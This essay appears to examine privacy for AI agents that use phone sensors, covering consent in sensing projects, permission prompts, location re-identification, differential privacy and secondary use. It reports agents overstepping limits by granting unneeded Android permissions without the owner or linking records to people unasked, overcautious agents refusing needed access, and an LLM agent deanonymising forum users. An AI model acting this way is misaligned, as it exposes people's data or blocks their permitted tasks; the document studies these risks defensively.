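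None of these arrangements clearly gave people control over data that someone else already had. Christin and colleagues describe no way for a DietSense participant to take back a photo shared with a nutritionist. Even when an application let people delete uploaded data, it typically didn't confirm that the server had deleted it.

The survey concludes that "tailored and practical privacy solutions are scarce", and that existing applications only partly addressed the threats, by controlling who could access the data. It does not count how many applications protected their participants. Participants relied mainly on the people running each project and usually could not check whether the promised protections were working. The survey also overstates what some projects had done. For example, it describes PEIR's selective hiding as a working feature, although Mun and colleagues had not yet added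 it to the live system.

### The volunteers and their supervisors

Few projects followed the CENS ideal. Most of the studies that Stopczynski and colleagues reviewed had not published a consent procedure. Where researchers reported one, participants signed a form or accepted terms while installing an application. People could usually join completely or not at all, although some studies let them skip questions or optional parts. Once participants agreed, researchers could generally analyse, change or redistribute the data within the terms of the consent, often after only basic removal of identifying details.

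The participants were also unusual. In the largest studies, they were mostly students at one university, members of a single community, or the researchers' friends and relatives. OtaSizzle, a Finnish study, recruited twenty students by email. PEIR's wider test was open to people who asked to join, according to Environmental Protection's *Researchers Create Personal Footprint Reports Using Cell Phones* (2008). Such volunteers probably trusted the researchers more than the public would, and cared more about the results.

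They often had institutional protection as well. In the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards approve and monitor research on people, and check how researchers obtain consent. Stopczynski and colleagues warn that these boards may lack the expertise to judge large sensor studies, but they can require changes before a study begins. A company can normally release an agent without this review.

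Staff could also explain a study in person. Evidence from medicine suggests that forms alone work poorly. Stopczynski and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which only 60% of patients understood the purpose and nature of the procedure they had agreed to, and a review of attempts to improve consent in which talking with another person worked best. Such conversations are practical for thirty PEIR users but not for thousands, let alone the hundreds of millions who use phone assistants.

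Showing people their own data may help them govern its collection. In *Exploring End User Preferences for Location Obfuscation* (2010), 32 people from 12 households collected two months of GPS data and then saw it in visualisations. Most understood how five ways of obscuring their location related to their own privacy concerns. This supports the CENS emphasis on legible data, but researchers guided the participants through theirs.

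### From thirty users to millions

Software can do much of what CENS proposed, at little extra cost per user. It can draw maps, explain results in plain language, keep data private by default, delete single items and record who has had access. Stopczynski and colleagues combined several of these functions in what they called Living Informed Consent. Participants could use a website or application to change their permissions, leave the study, request deletion of their data and see who was analysing it. They could also agree to share a simple result, such as the cities they visited, instead of every location.

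Face-to-face explanation is harder to replace. An agent could answer questions such as "Who has my recording?" at any hour, but it would be explaining the practices of the company that made it. Its answers should therefore come from a record that the language model cannot change, and the user should be able to open that record directly.

Negotiation within a group also depended on the group being small enough to discuss a new use of its data, which thirty million people can't do. Shilton and colleagues hoped that online forums and public debate would help, and pointed to the protests over Facebook's terms of use. Protests can change a company's policy, but they usually start after people have discovered a problem. Kang and Shilton's guardians might represent large numbers of users better, since a guardian with many clients could refuse a new purpose for all of them at once. A provider could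 also give a panel of users, chosen by lot, the time and independent advice to examine its plans.

The largest difference may be motivation. PEIR participants had a reason to study their trips, because changing a route could reduce their pollution. The walker only wants to know what is singing and has little reason to review the recording afterwards. A provider therefore can't assume that a user who doesn't object has agreed, and its default settings have to protect people who never open the controls.

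Some researchers responded to the weaknesses of consent by no longer promising confidentiality. Stopczynski and colleagues describe Open Consent, in which volunteers agree to unrestricted disclosure of their data. The Personal Genome Project uses this approach with people willing to give up privacy for the public good. It lets researchers be honest about what they can guarantee, but it suits a small group of committed volunteers much better than people who need an assistant for everyday tasks.

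### Duties for an agent's provider

A provider that accepted the CENS view would first owe its users a readable log of every sensor use. The entry for the bird song might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 2:12 p.m. |
| Reason | You asked, "What's that bird?" |
| Sensors | Microphone for ten seconds; approximate location once |
| Sent to | The bird identification service |
| Result | Song thrush |
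| Deletion | Phone: 2:13 p.m. Identification service: confirmed at 2:14 p.m. |

Ordinary code should write the log entry when the agent makes the tool call, since a misled language model could invent an innocent reason. If the agent opened the microphone without a request, the entry would record that. Anyone who read the log could learn a lot about the walker's day, so the phone should store it locally and delete old entries.

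The provider should also set different rules for recordings that a user requested and recordings that nobody requested. Christin and colleagues describe an application design that discards stored sensor data unless the participant reviews it and agrees to share it. An agent that recorded a bird on its own initiative could keep the clip on the phone for an hour, then erase it if the walker did not respond. If the walker had asked for an identification, a review would only delay the answer.

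Deletion should extend to every company that received the data. The provider would pass on the request and report which recipients confirmed the deletion and which did not reply. It would also need to explain what deletion cannot undo. PEIR's totals still included the effect of deleted trips, and a company that has trained a model on a recording may similarly delete the file without removing its influence on the model. Stopczynski and colleagues also suggest freezing a copy of the data behind each published scientific result so that others can check it, and participants could not later withdraw their data from that copy.

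Users would need to renew permissions regularly. *Four Billion Little Brothers?* suggests requiring people to return periodically to review what they share. An agent's provider could send a short monthly summary that listed recordings the user didn't request first. If the user ignored the summary, the agent could still use the microphone when asked, but could no longer turn it on by itself. Otherwise, people would approve the renewal without reading it, as they do with other prompts.

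Users should also have a say in new uses of their data. Suppose the provider wanted to train a speech recogniser on recordings made to identify birds. It would publish the proposal and submit it to the user panel, which could reject it or demand changes. If the panel approved, the provider would still ask each user separately, exclude the recordings of anyone who did not answer, and continue to identify birds for those who refused. A contract or law would need to give the panel the power to block a proposal, because a company could otherwise consult its users and then go ahead anyway. Even then, the panel would represent only the people who use the agent, not passers-by whose voices were recorded.

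## Whether permissions match what people want

Supporters of permission prompts assume that people's answers show what they want. Researchers have tested this since 2012, first with phone apps and more recently with AI agents. They compared the permissions people granted with what the task needed, or with what the same people said about particular uses of their data. None of these researchers watched people decide whether an agent could open a microphone, so the results only partly apply to the walker.

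### Permissions for phone apps

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android used to show before it installed an app. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed others in a laboratory. Egelman (2012), a member of the team, presented the main figures at a conference. In the survey, 17.5% said they looked at permissions. In the laboratory, 17% looked at them while installing an app, and 42% did not know that permissions existed, so they could hardly have chosen them.

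For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use for a week. The phones logged 27 million data points on apps' use of protected resources, or about 107,000 per person per day, and took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. One screenshot was taken during a game of Solitaire, when Spotify scanned for nearby wifi networks. Participants later reviewed moments like this and said whether they would have blocked the access. At least 80% would have blocked something, and participants objected to more than a third of the requests overall.

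Runtime permissions, which replaced the list of permissions shown at installation, give people some idea of why an app is requesting access, but one answer usually covers later requests too. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) tested how well that first answer matches what people want later. In the study, 131 people spent an average of 32 days each using phones that sometimes displayed a prompt about an app's recent access, and they answered whether they would have allowed it. They would have refused 60% of the requests. Applying a person's first answer to later requests matched what they wanted 84% of the time, compared with 25% for the old installation list. The participants' answers did not block anything, so refusing had no drawbacks for them and 60% may be too high.

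Many participants based their decisions partly on which app was on the screen and whether they could see the app making the request. Agents often work out of sight, and people are less likely to approve of what an app does when they can't see it. If a user allows microphone access while looking at the agent, that is weak evidence that they would also allow a recording an hour later with the phone in their pocket.

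### What people grant to agents

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as booking a flight. For each piece of data, they chose whether the assistant should share it always, only this time, not this time or never. In five questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need. Participants were probably more careful than usual, because the researchers first asked about their attitudes to privacy and warned them in every question that the assistant might collect too much.

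Even so, 97% granted too much at least once, and 90% did so for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. They were more cautious about data they recognised as sensitive, withholding a Social Security number 46% of the time when a task needed it. But they shared the name of a Slack workspace unnecessarily in 89% of cases, perhaps because they were unsure what it was for.

When the assistant requested unnecessary data and participants believed the task needed it, they shared it in 78.2% of decisions. When they recognised that the data was unnecessary, they still shared it in about 38% of decisions. Clearer explanations would probably reduce unnecessary sharing but not end it. Apple used findings of this kind to argue against relying on consent, but they also show that people can learn from an agent's mistakes. The share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17% to 26% when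 the assistant requested data it did not need.

### Approvals in use

The best figures from everyday use come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless.

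To measure what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default reviewer. The testers had none of their own files at risk, and might have been more careful if they had. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so low stakes do not explain why the testers became less careful as it went on. Software practitioners described similar habits in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey. They also judged the same permission differently depending on its scope, the task and the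 environment.

Defenders of prompts can cite another Anthropic figure, that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read some of what an agent shows them. A plan describes a whole task, while a prompt about a single command may mean little by itself. The walker might pay more attention to one question about the whole bird-song request than to separate prompts for the location, the recording and the upload.

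Showing people fewer prompts is not enough by itself, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

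| Group | Prompts per person | Extra actions blocked | Approval rate when prompted about an extra action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI model reviewed first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which only postponed the decision. They also approved 24 of 56 extra actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. Yan could not establish why this group approved more. The comparison is imperfect because this group saw prompts only for actions they had set to "ask". Some extra actions may also have been welcome, since 88% of the group that decided everything approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

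Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control, with no reliable difference between the groups. A company therefore can't use people's reports of feeling in control to show that its prompts protect them.

### Software that predicts the answer

If people answer prompts carelessly and avoid firm rules, software could predict their choices. In 2017, Wijesekera and colleagues built a predictor that used a person's past decisions, what was on the screen, and habits such as whether they locked the phone. It prompted the person only when its confidence was low. It matched participants' answers 95 to 97% of the time, compared with 84% for asking at first use.

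Agents handle a much wider range of data than the phone apps in that study. Wu and colleagues used a language model to predict each participant's sharing decisions from their earlier decisions, some personal details such as age range, and recommendations based on people who had answered similarly. The model was 85.1% accurate. Without the participant's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, no better than predicting "always share" every time, which would have been correct for 69% of the test data. With one to four earlier queries, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

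A stricter setting, in which the software decided only when its confidence was high, reached 94.4% but covered just 25.9% of requests, so the user would still have to answer nearly three out of four.

The test also used only "always share" and "never share" answers. It left out answers that applied to a single occasion, which were probably the hardest to predict and made up more than half of the participants' answers to ordinary requests. Accuracy was above 90% for about a third of participants, but only 49% for one who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. Because the predictor learns from people's answers, it can also learn their over-permissioning.

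In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) compared ways of dividing permission decisions between the user and software. They built six permission assistants and tested them in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and AI help could make deciding less tiring, but no design was best in every situation. One assistant turned single decisions into broader rules that did not always fit later cases. Tests with simulated users can reveal this problem, but measuring how often it happens requires data from real use.

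### Agents that answer the prompts themselves

An agent that operates a phone's screen may also encounter Android's own permission prompts and tap "Allow" without consulting the owner. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four AI models on 67 ordinary phone tasks. During each task, the researchers displayed an artificial permission prompt. Some prompts requested access the task needed, such as the microphone for a video meeting. Others requested access the task did not need, such as the microphone for a clock app so that its user could stop alarms by voice.

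The researchers then added instructions for the models to check whether the task required the permission. The short version was a question, and the longer one listed four steps and told the model to refuse anything not strictly necessary.

| Model | Unneeded access granted: no instruction | Short | Longer | Needed access granted: no instruction | Short | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 31.8% |
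| Qwen | 56.1% | 18.2% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 52.9% |
| Doubao | 26.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% | 74.2% | 68.2% | 27.9% |
| GPT | 25.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 34.9% | 16.2% |

The longer instruction stopped nearly all the unneeded grants, but it also made the models refuse most of the access their tasks needed. With a similar instruction, the walker's agent might refuse the microphone to the app meant to record the bird.

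The name of the requesting app also affected the result. During calendar tasks, the models granted a request 26 times out of 32 when it came from the calendar app, and never when the identical request came from a music app. It is sensible to be suspicious of an unrelated app, but an app's name is weak evidence of what it needs. The prompts were artificial and covered only five apps, and newer models may do better. A phone could avoid the problem by ignoring simulated taps on permission prompts, so that the owner has to answer them.

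### From data types to live sensors

Most of the data covered by the survey by Wu and colleagues already exists when an agent requests it. A passport number is the same everywhere, so its owner can reasonably decide in advance who may have it. A microphone would pick up different things in a kitchen than at an airport, so "always share" covers much more for a microphone than for a passport number, and a person's earlier answers are a weaker guide to the next one.

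The predictor's results for different kinds of data suggest the same difficulty. It was 100% accurate for fitness goals, about which people mostly agreed, but 75.9% accurate for travel itineraries and 63.2% for travel history. It also wrongly allowed 28.6% of the requests for travel history that people would have refused. Repeated location readings amount to a travel history, so the overall accuracy of 85.1% is probably too high an estimate for location. The two phone studies included location but not the microphone or camera, so there is no comparable accuracy figure for sound or pictures.

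The findings about attention should carry over better, since people tire of prompts whatever the prompts are about. The exact rates may differ, because "Use the microphone?" is easier to understand than a line of code, and someone out walking sees far fewer prompts in an hour than a programmer does.

### The arithmetic of prompting

In Yan's experiment, people who decided every action spent 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or 7.9 seconds each. The group with standing rules took 9.0 seconds per prompt. If someone gives an agent 20 errands a day and each needs two sensor calls, as the bird-song request does, the agent makes 40 calls a day, or 280 a week.

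| Approach | Prompts per week | Time per week | Software's mistakes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 280 | 37 to 42 minutes | None |
| Predict every answer (85.1% accurate) | None | None | About 42 |
| Predict only when confident (94.4% accurate) | About 207 | 27 to 31 minutes | About 4 |

The owner would be interrupted 40 times a day, though for only five or six minutes in total, and would make mistakes too. The cautious predictor removes only about ten of those interruptions.

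The predictor allowed 15.2% of the requests that people would have refused and refused 14.8% of those they would have allowed. If the owner wanted to allow 69% of the calls, as in the test data, the 42 mistakes a week would consist of about 13 unwanted sensor readings and 29 wrongly blocked ones. If the owner wanted to refuse 60%, as people did in the 2017 phone study, the accuracy would be the same, but there would be about 26 unwanted readings, twice as many, and 17 wrongly blocked ones.

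Prompts become impractical when an agent senses continuously. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that people who decided a tenth of their apps' requests by hand would see a prompt every three minutes, which implies a request about every 18 seconds. Someone who decided every request, at eight seconds each, would spend nearly half their time on prompts. An assistant that listens for birds all afternoon would need either one permission for the whole afternoon or software that decides on its owner's behalf.

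### The cost of a wrong answer

If the software wrongly blocks access to the microphone, the walker may miss the bird or have to ask again. A private conversation may reach a company's server if the software wrongly allows access, and the walker can't take it back. Michael and Roesner cite a news report that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house.

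Software should allow access only when the probability that the owner wants it, *p*, is greater than *A* / (*A* + *D*), where *A* is the harm from a wrong "allow" and *D* is the harm from a wrong "deny". Above that threshold, the expected harm from allowing, (1 − *p*) × *A*, is less than the expected harm from denying, *p* × *D*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If an unwanted recording is twenty times as bad as a missed recording of a bird, the threshold is just over 95%.

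The software can also ask the owner. Suppose a prompt is a fifth as bad as a missed bird and the owner always answers correctly. The software should then allow access without asking only if the probability that the owner wants it is above 99%, refuse without asking if it is below 20%, and ask in between. Asking is less useful when the owner is tired of prompts, because an owner who approves everything gives the software no new information.

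Anthropic faced a similar choice when it designed the classifier for Claude Code. A fast first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of the agent going too far. Adding a slower second check cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised missed cases to 17%, although the test included only 52 real cases. Anthropic accepted this partly because it did not intend the classifier to replace careful human review of high-stakes work. In most of the missed cases it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A microphone classifier could make the same mistake by treating permission to record one bird as permission to record the next.

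A wrong refusal does little harm in programming, where the agent can usually try another way, but it can do far more when the agent needs a sensor. For a blind person using the camera to cross a road, *D* may be larger than *A*. The threshold that protects the walker's conversations would be dangerous for that person, so a phone maker can't choose one setting that suits both.

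## Whether sensor data can be separated from identity

An unwanted recording would do less harm if nobody could tell whose phone had made it. Companies also have a legal reason to make recordings anonymous, because European law does not treat anonymous data as personal data. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) write in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* that the legal test for anonymity takes into account both current technology and future developments. A provider that removed names from its users' recordings would therefore still have to consider whether someone could work out the names later.

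### How sensing projects hid their participants

The simplest way to separate sensor data from identity is to replace each name with a pseudonym, such as a random number. But all of a person's readings still carry the same number, so anyone who identifies one reading has identified them all. Krumm (2007), in *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, recalls that a reporter identified the person behind number 4417749 from search queries that AOL had released.

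Cloaking replaces a sender's exact position with an area containing at least *k* participants, so the recipient can't distinguish the sender from at least *k* − 1 others. This is called k-anonymity. If *k* is 20, the area might be a few streets in a city or a whole forest in the country. The protection weakens when someone sends several reports under one pseudonym. If a walker reports from the same forest on three days, the other 19 people will probably differ each time, and the walker may be the only person in all three groups.

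Drawing the area also requires someone to know where everyone is. To avoid this, Christin, Guillemet and colleagues proposed in *Privacy-preserving Collaborative Path Hiding for Participatory Sensing Applications* that phones exchange readings when their owners meet, so that each person uploads parts of other people's paths. They simulated this with one day of GPS traces from 97 people. When phones exchanged everything they held and waited for a meeting before uploading, every reading a participant uploaded came from someone else. When phones uploaded every hour regardless, an average of only 17% of the readings came from someone else, because many people had not met anyone yet. Participants also have to trust the people they meet with their paths, and the method cannot help someone who meets nobody.

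*Participatory Privacy* (De Cristofaro and Soriente, 2012) describes PEPSI, a system that hides the content of sensor reports from the company that delivers them. A phone encrypts a temperature reading with a key derived from labels such as "temperature" and "Central Park", and attaches a code computed from the same labels. An authorised subscriber to those readings computes an identical code. The company forwards the report when the codes match, without learning what they stand for. Encrypting the reading and computing the code took less than a tenth of a second on a Nokia N900 phone. But the mobile network operator still knows which phone sent the report and roughly where it was, so participants have to trust the operator not to pass that on.

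### A report through AnonySense

Cornelius, Kapadia and colleagues (2008), in *AnonySense*, went further and tried to stop anyone from linking a report to a person or to that person's other reports. Suppose a bird charity wants recordings of dawn song from a city's parks. With AnonySense, the process would work like this:

1. Each volunteer's phone registers with a registration authority, which checks the phone's software and installs a signing key. The phone's signatures prove that some registered phone sent a message, but not which one.
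2. The charity sends a task to a task service, specifying the place, the sensor and an expiry date.
3. The registration authority counts the phones that meet the task's conditions and approves the task only if there are enough of them. Otherwise, someone could write a task that fitted a single person.
4. Phones contact the task service at random intervals and download every recent task, including ones they already have. Requesting only new tasks would reveal when a phone last connected, which could help the service recognise it.
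5. A phone that meets the conditions makes the recording, then signs and encrypts a report. It sends the report through a mix network, a chain of servers that hold messages back and forward them mixed with other people's. The phone also changes its network address for each session.
6. A report service checks the signature and combines the reports, and the charity collects the result.

Volunteers have to trust their phone's software and the registration authority, which knows who they are and could expose them by conspiring with another party. They do not have to trust the task service, the report service or the charity with their identity. Reports may arrive late and out of order, because a faster relay would let an observer link messages by their timing. That delay would be acceptable for a charity collecting recordings, but not for a walker who wants to know what is singing.

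A larger problem is that AnonySense "does not address the leakage of private information through the reported data", as Cornelius and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, a report from Alice's office suggests that Alice sent it, no matter how well the network hides the phone.

### From a track to a home address

Krumm tested how much a GPS track reveals once the name is removed. He used data from the cars of 172 drivers whose addresses he knew, with at least two weeks of data for each driver. A simple program estimated each driver's home as the middle of the car's last stops before 3 a.m. each day. Half of the estimates were within about 61 metres of the driver's home. Krumm then looked up the estimated homes in a free online directory and got the right name for about 5% of the drivers. A major obstacle was that the directory listed only 33% of the drivers at their actual addresses.

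To stop the program from finding any correct addresses, he had to delete every point within two kilometres of home or round every position to a five-kilometre grid. That grid is coarser than the two-kilometre squares Android used for approximate locations before Android 17.

A workplace narrows the possibilities further. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, used synthetic data that the US Census Bureau had derived from the records of about 103 million workers. They calculated how many workers shared each combination of home and workplace:

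| How precisely someone knows both places | Median number of workers who share the pair |
|---|---|
| Census block, often one city block | 1 |
| Census tract, roughly the size of a postcode area | 21 |
| County | 34,980 |

Blurring a location track by about a kilometre would hide the exact buildings but still reveal the census tracts of a person's home and workplace, and that pair of tracts was unique for 5% of workers. An agent that takes a location reading for every errand would soon record both places.

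### Four points among a million people

An attacker may be able to identify someone in location data without knowing their home or workplace. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of people in the phone records of 1.5 million. An attacker could learn such points from social media posts or by seeing the person in the street.

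A simple calculation shows why so few points are enough. Suppose a million people live in a region with 10,000 phone masts, and each point identifies the nearest mast and the hour. If everyone moved at random, about 100 people would be near any given mast in any given hour, so the first point would leave about 100 candidates. Each candidate would have a one in 10,000 chance of also matching the second point, so there would be about a 1% chance that anyone else matched both. After four points, the chance would be one in ten billion.

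People don't move at random, so some points reveal less. Suppose an attacker knows that the walker was at home at 10 p.m. on Monday and Tuesday. If 100 neighbours match the first point, perhaps 80 of them also match the second. If one in 20 of those 80 works near the walker's office, four also match a point there on Wednesday morning. If each of those four has a one in 40 chance of being near the same wood as the walker on Saturday afternoon, there is roughly a 10% chance that someone else matches all four points.

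Farzanehfar and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from one million people. Two location points singled out 69% of them, three 93% and four 98%. More than 85% of the activity in an average person's records came from ten places. When the researchers replaced people's usual places with randomly chosen ones in a statistical model, the model overestimated how many people were unique. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* cites an analysis of 50,000 people's phone records which found that their movements could be predicted with at most 93% accuracy.

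The figures vary between places. In phone data from Shenzhen, four points singled out nearly 75% of people, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*.

Some researchers have argued that these figures come from small datasets, and that a person would not stand out in the records of a whole country. One of them, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues objected that his method assumes everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person. When they tested it on their own data, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the real figure was about 70%. Their own model estimates that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. They also calculated a lower bound of 22%, which is still far above the 5%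 risk that a United Nations data centre treats as acceptable.

### A Japanese dataset put back on the map

In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization* (2025), Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi tested a public dataset of the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days. The dataset's publishers had replaced coordinates with positions on an unnamed grid, and dates with day numbers starting from zero.

Mishra and colleagues compared where the people gathered with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying eight combinations of rotation and reflection. Nagoya matched almost perfectly. They then used commuting patterns to identify the weekends and five other days off. Only one starting date between 2015 and 2024, 15 September 2019, matched all five to public holidays. With that starting date, the day with unusually little movement was the day Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan.

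After the researchers restored the map and calendar, two points singled out about 97% of people. Home and workplace alone were enough for 68%, and adding another frequently visited place raised this to 91%. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to name anyone.

### From a unique track to a name

A location track can be unique to one person without revealing who that person is. In *The Third-Party Access Effect*, a study of educational data, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) warn that uniqueness measures may overestimate the risk of re-identification. Attacks have often re-identified far fewer people than the theoretical figures suggest. *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a test of seven methods in which the best re-identified only 20% of people, partly because the datasets recorded different places and times.

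Identifying someone from a few clues used to take either a matching dataset or a patient investigator, but language models are making it cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave an AI agent summaries of what 338 people had written on the discussion site Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed. The agent searched the web and named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly. It cost $1 to $4 per person and took minutes, while an investigator could take hours. The test was easier than most real cases because all 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their real names and probably had not tried to hide.

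Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed, and judged that it had correctly named nine of 33 scientists. They emphasise that such agents use the same clues as a skilled investigator, so the main change is the cost. Someone who would never have paid an investigator to identify a thousand strangers could now have an agent do it for a few thousand dollars.

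Agents can also identify people from sparse records. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues tested them on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. With the fewest clues, agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. In other tests, agents sometimes linked records to a person without being asked to identify anyone.

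These experiments mostly used text and ratings, so they do not show how often an agent could name someone from a location track. But an agent could help with the step where Krumm's attack often failed. If a directory did not list the resident of a house, the agent could search for a local news story, a race result or a staff page that connected the neighbourhood with the workplace. In 2025, ChatGPT users also found that OpenAI's o3 model could often work out where a photograph had been taken.

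### Voices, movement and wifi

A voice can identify someone even if the recording isn't labelled with a name or location, because speaker-recognition software can compare the voice with earlier recordings. Changing the pitch would make this harder, but the speaker might still mention a name or an address. Motion sensors record a person's walk, which can be distinctive enough for software to recognise if it has measured that walk before.

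Other signals can reveal a person's location when GPS data is missing. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals* found that the positions of about 20 wifi routers per person were enough to locate students 90% of the time. Anyone with a student's wifi records could look up those positions through a commercial service, so deleting the GPS data would have done little to protect the student.

### How much noise privacy needs

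Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what an attacker can learn about people, whatever else the attacker knows. A method of publishing statistics is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

Suppose a park publishes the number of people who recorded a bird there on Saturday. One person can change that count by at most one, so the park can add noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 1, the noise is less than three in either direction 95% of the time, so if the true count is 1,000, the published figure will usually be between 997 and 1,003.

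Location needs a different version of differential privacy, called geo-indistinguishability, which makes nearby places hard to tell apart. It moves each reading in a random direction by a random distance that averages 2/ε. With ε = 1 per kilometre, the probabilities that two places a kilometre apart produce the same reported position differ by at most a factor of about 2.7. The reading moves two kilometres on average, which would still be accurate enough for identifying a bird.

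Protecting many readings from one person takes much more noise, because each one reveals a little more. To give 100 readings the same total protection as one, each can use only a hundredth of ε:

| What someone publishes | Typical noise with the same total protection |
|---|---|
| One count | Within 3 of the true count, 95% of the time |
| 100 counts that could all include the same person | Each within 300 of the true count, 95% of the time |
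| One location | Moved 2 km on average |
| 100 locations from one person's track | Each moved 200 km on average |

An error of 300 matters little in a count of a city's 100,000 commuters, but moving every point of a track by 200 kilometres makes the track useless. Moving each reading by only two kilometres would not protect the walker's home, because independent errors tend to cancel out when averaged. The average of 100 independently moved readings from the same house would typically be only about 250 metres from it. OpenClaw's slowly changing offsets reduce this problem because repeated readings share much of their error.

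Mishra and colleagues found a similar conflict when they added noise to the Japanese data. With a privacy setting based on a one-kilometre radius, Nagoya was still the best match. All three kinds of protection they tested left much of the data's structure in place at settings that kept the data useful, and badly distorted the data at settings strong enough to hide that structure.

### What a provider could release

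A provider could safely publish how many people heard a song thrush in each district each week, if it added enough random noise to the counts and left out districts with very few users. It should not publish individual tracks, even with random numbers in place of names. Researchers who need to study tracks could send their questions to the organisation that holds the data and receive only noisy totals.

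Even totals can expose a group. In November 2017, the fitness app Strava published a world map that combined its users' runs and bicycle rides, without names or separate tracks. In January 2018, an Australian student, Nathan Ruser, pointed out that it showed the outlines of military bases. In parts of Syria and Afghanistan, foreign soldiers were among the few people using the app, so their exercise routes stood out against a dark map. Adding enough noise to the data to hide each soldier would not have hidden a route that many of them ran. A publisher also has to consider what a total reveals about a place, and sometimes leave the place off the map.

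Removing a user's name from sensor data does not make the user anonymous to the agent's provider. The agent usually works through an account, and its other tasks may involve the user's calendar, contacts and home address. Even without an account, if someone records a bird on a walk and then asks the agent to order a taxi home, the provider may be able to match the time and location of the unnamed recording to the taxi order.

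The provider could still hide the walker's identity from the bird identification service by forwarding each clip with an approximate location and a new random number, so that the service could not easily combine the requests into a track. The provider itself would know who had asked and where they had been, unless the phone identified the bird without sending the clip.

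## Whether collection keeps to its first purpose

A provider that knows who recorded a bird, and when and where, could use that information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, which is called secondary use. Scope creep is the gradual or sudden widening of what a system collects, who may use the data, or why they may use it. People can seldom agree to later uses in advance because, as Guo and colleagues point out, nobody has imagined most of them when collection begins. They suggest that every service run an "evolving notice center", where users could see who is using their data and how long it will be kept.

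Here is what happened to the stated purpose in six cases:

| Case | What people were told | What changed | Who changed it | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Only for contact tracing | Police could obtain the data | Nobody; an existing law already allowed it | A 2021 law restricted police to serious crimes |
| SafeWA, Western Australia | Only for contact tracing | Police obtained check-ins | Police, using existing powers | A 2021 law ended general police access |
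| La Liga's football app | The microphone would help find unlicensed broadcasts | A fans' app began listening for matches | La Liga, through an update | Press coverage, a regulator and the end of the season |
| Lower Merion laptops | Parents received no proper notice | Theft tracking photographed pupils at home | Staff who left tracking on | A family's lawsuit |
| Pokémon Go scans | Optional scans would help build 3D maps | The scans trained a general mapping model | Niantic, the game's developer | Nothing |
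| Android earthquake alerts | Phones would help detect earthquakes | No publicly known change | Nobody | Not applicable |

These cases can't show how often secondary use happens. The first four became widely known through a question in parliament, an audit, news reports and a lawsuit. Projects that keep to their purpose attract little attention, and some secondary use may never be discovered. The cases are more useful for comparing protections, since they show which ones failed when someone wanted the data.

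### Contact tracing and the police

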